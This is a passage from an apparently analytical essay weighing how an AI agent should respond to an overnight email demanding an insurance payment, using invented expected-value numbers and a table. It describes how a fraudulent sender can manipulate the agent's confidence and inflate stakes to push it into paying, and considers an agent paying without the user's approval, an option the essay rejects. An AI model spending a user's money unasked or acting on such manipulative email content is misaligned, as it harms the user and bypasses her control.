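Under this rule, the agent does not pay the bill. She loses nothing if the email is a fraud, but if it is real, she wakes up uninsured even though her agent read the email four and a half hours earlier. The rule works better if it allows the agent to alert her, but an ordinary notification on a silent phone would not wake her, so the agent needs a way to make the phone ring.

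#### Act only reversibly

This rule gives the agent much more to do. It can search her mail for earlier reminders. This is a good test because American insurers generally have to give around ten days' notice before they cancel a policy for non-payment. It can also check whether the policy number is hers, look up the insurer's real website without using the link in the email, and prepare the payment for her to approve.

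It is unclear whether paying counts as reversible. A real insurer would probably refund a mistaken payment, but if the email came from a thief, getting the money back through the card company could take weeks. Reversibility therefore depends on whether the email is genuine, which the agent is unsure about. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, since the house could burn down while it is uninsured.

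#### Act on expected benefit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that letting the policy lapse would cost her $100 in fees and trouble, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of an uninsured $200,000 loss before she renews, which adds an expected $20. Paying a real bill that she wants paid is then worth $120. Paying a false bill, or one for a policy she meant to drop, costs her $180. A phone call disturbs sleep she values at $10. She answers 70% of the time, and when she does, she decides correctly.

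If the agent is 85% sure that the bill is real and that she wants it paid, paying at once is worth 0.85 × $120 − 0.15 × $180, or $75. The table compares this with the alternatives and with a case where the agent is only 20% sure.

| What the agent does | 85% sure | 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Pays without asking | +$75 | −$120 |
| Rings her, and pays only if she agrees | +$61 | +$7 |
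| Rings her, and pays just before 6 if she doesn't answer | +$84 | −$29 |

Calling her is worthwhile in both cases. The disagreement is over what to do if she doesn't pick up, which depends on the agent's confidence, and a clever sender can influence that. The sender can also inflate the stakes. If the email warns that she could lose everything she owns, and this leads the agent to value the policy at $1,200 instead of $120, paying without asking has an expected value of +$96 even when the agent is only 20% sure. An agent that follows this rule must at least estimate the stakes from a source other than the email.

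Some products don't leave this decision to the model. ChatGPT Wallet completes purchases only with the user's approval, as Ortiz notes, so a dot that relied on it couldn't pay while the teacher slept. She might regret that on this one night. If her agent accepted narrower standing permissions, she could write in advance that it may pay her insurer up to $200, using the account details she has used before. That is close to OpenAI's own example about bills, and it would let her make the decision while awake and unhurried.

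Without such a permission, the agent should check what it can, prepare the payment and ring her, perhaps at half past five, when she loses only an hour's sleep. If she doesn't answer, it should not pay. On the numbers above, not paying costs her about $23 when the agent has good reason to be 85% sure, and saves her $36 when the true figure is 20%. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of email apart, paying without an answer makes sense only if more than about six in ten are reliable. That seems unlikely for emails that arrive in the middle of the night and demand money within four hours.
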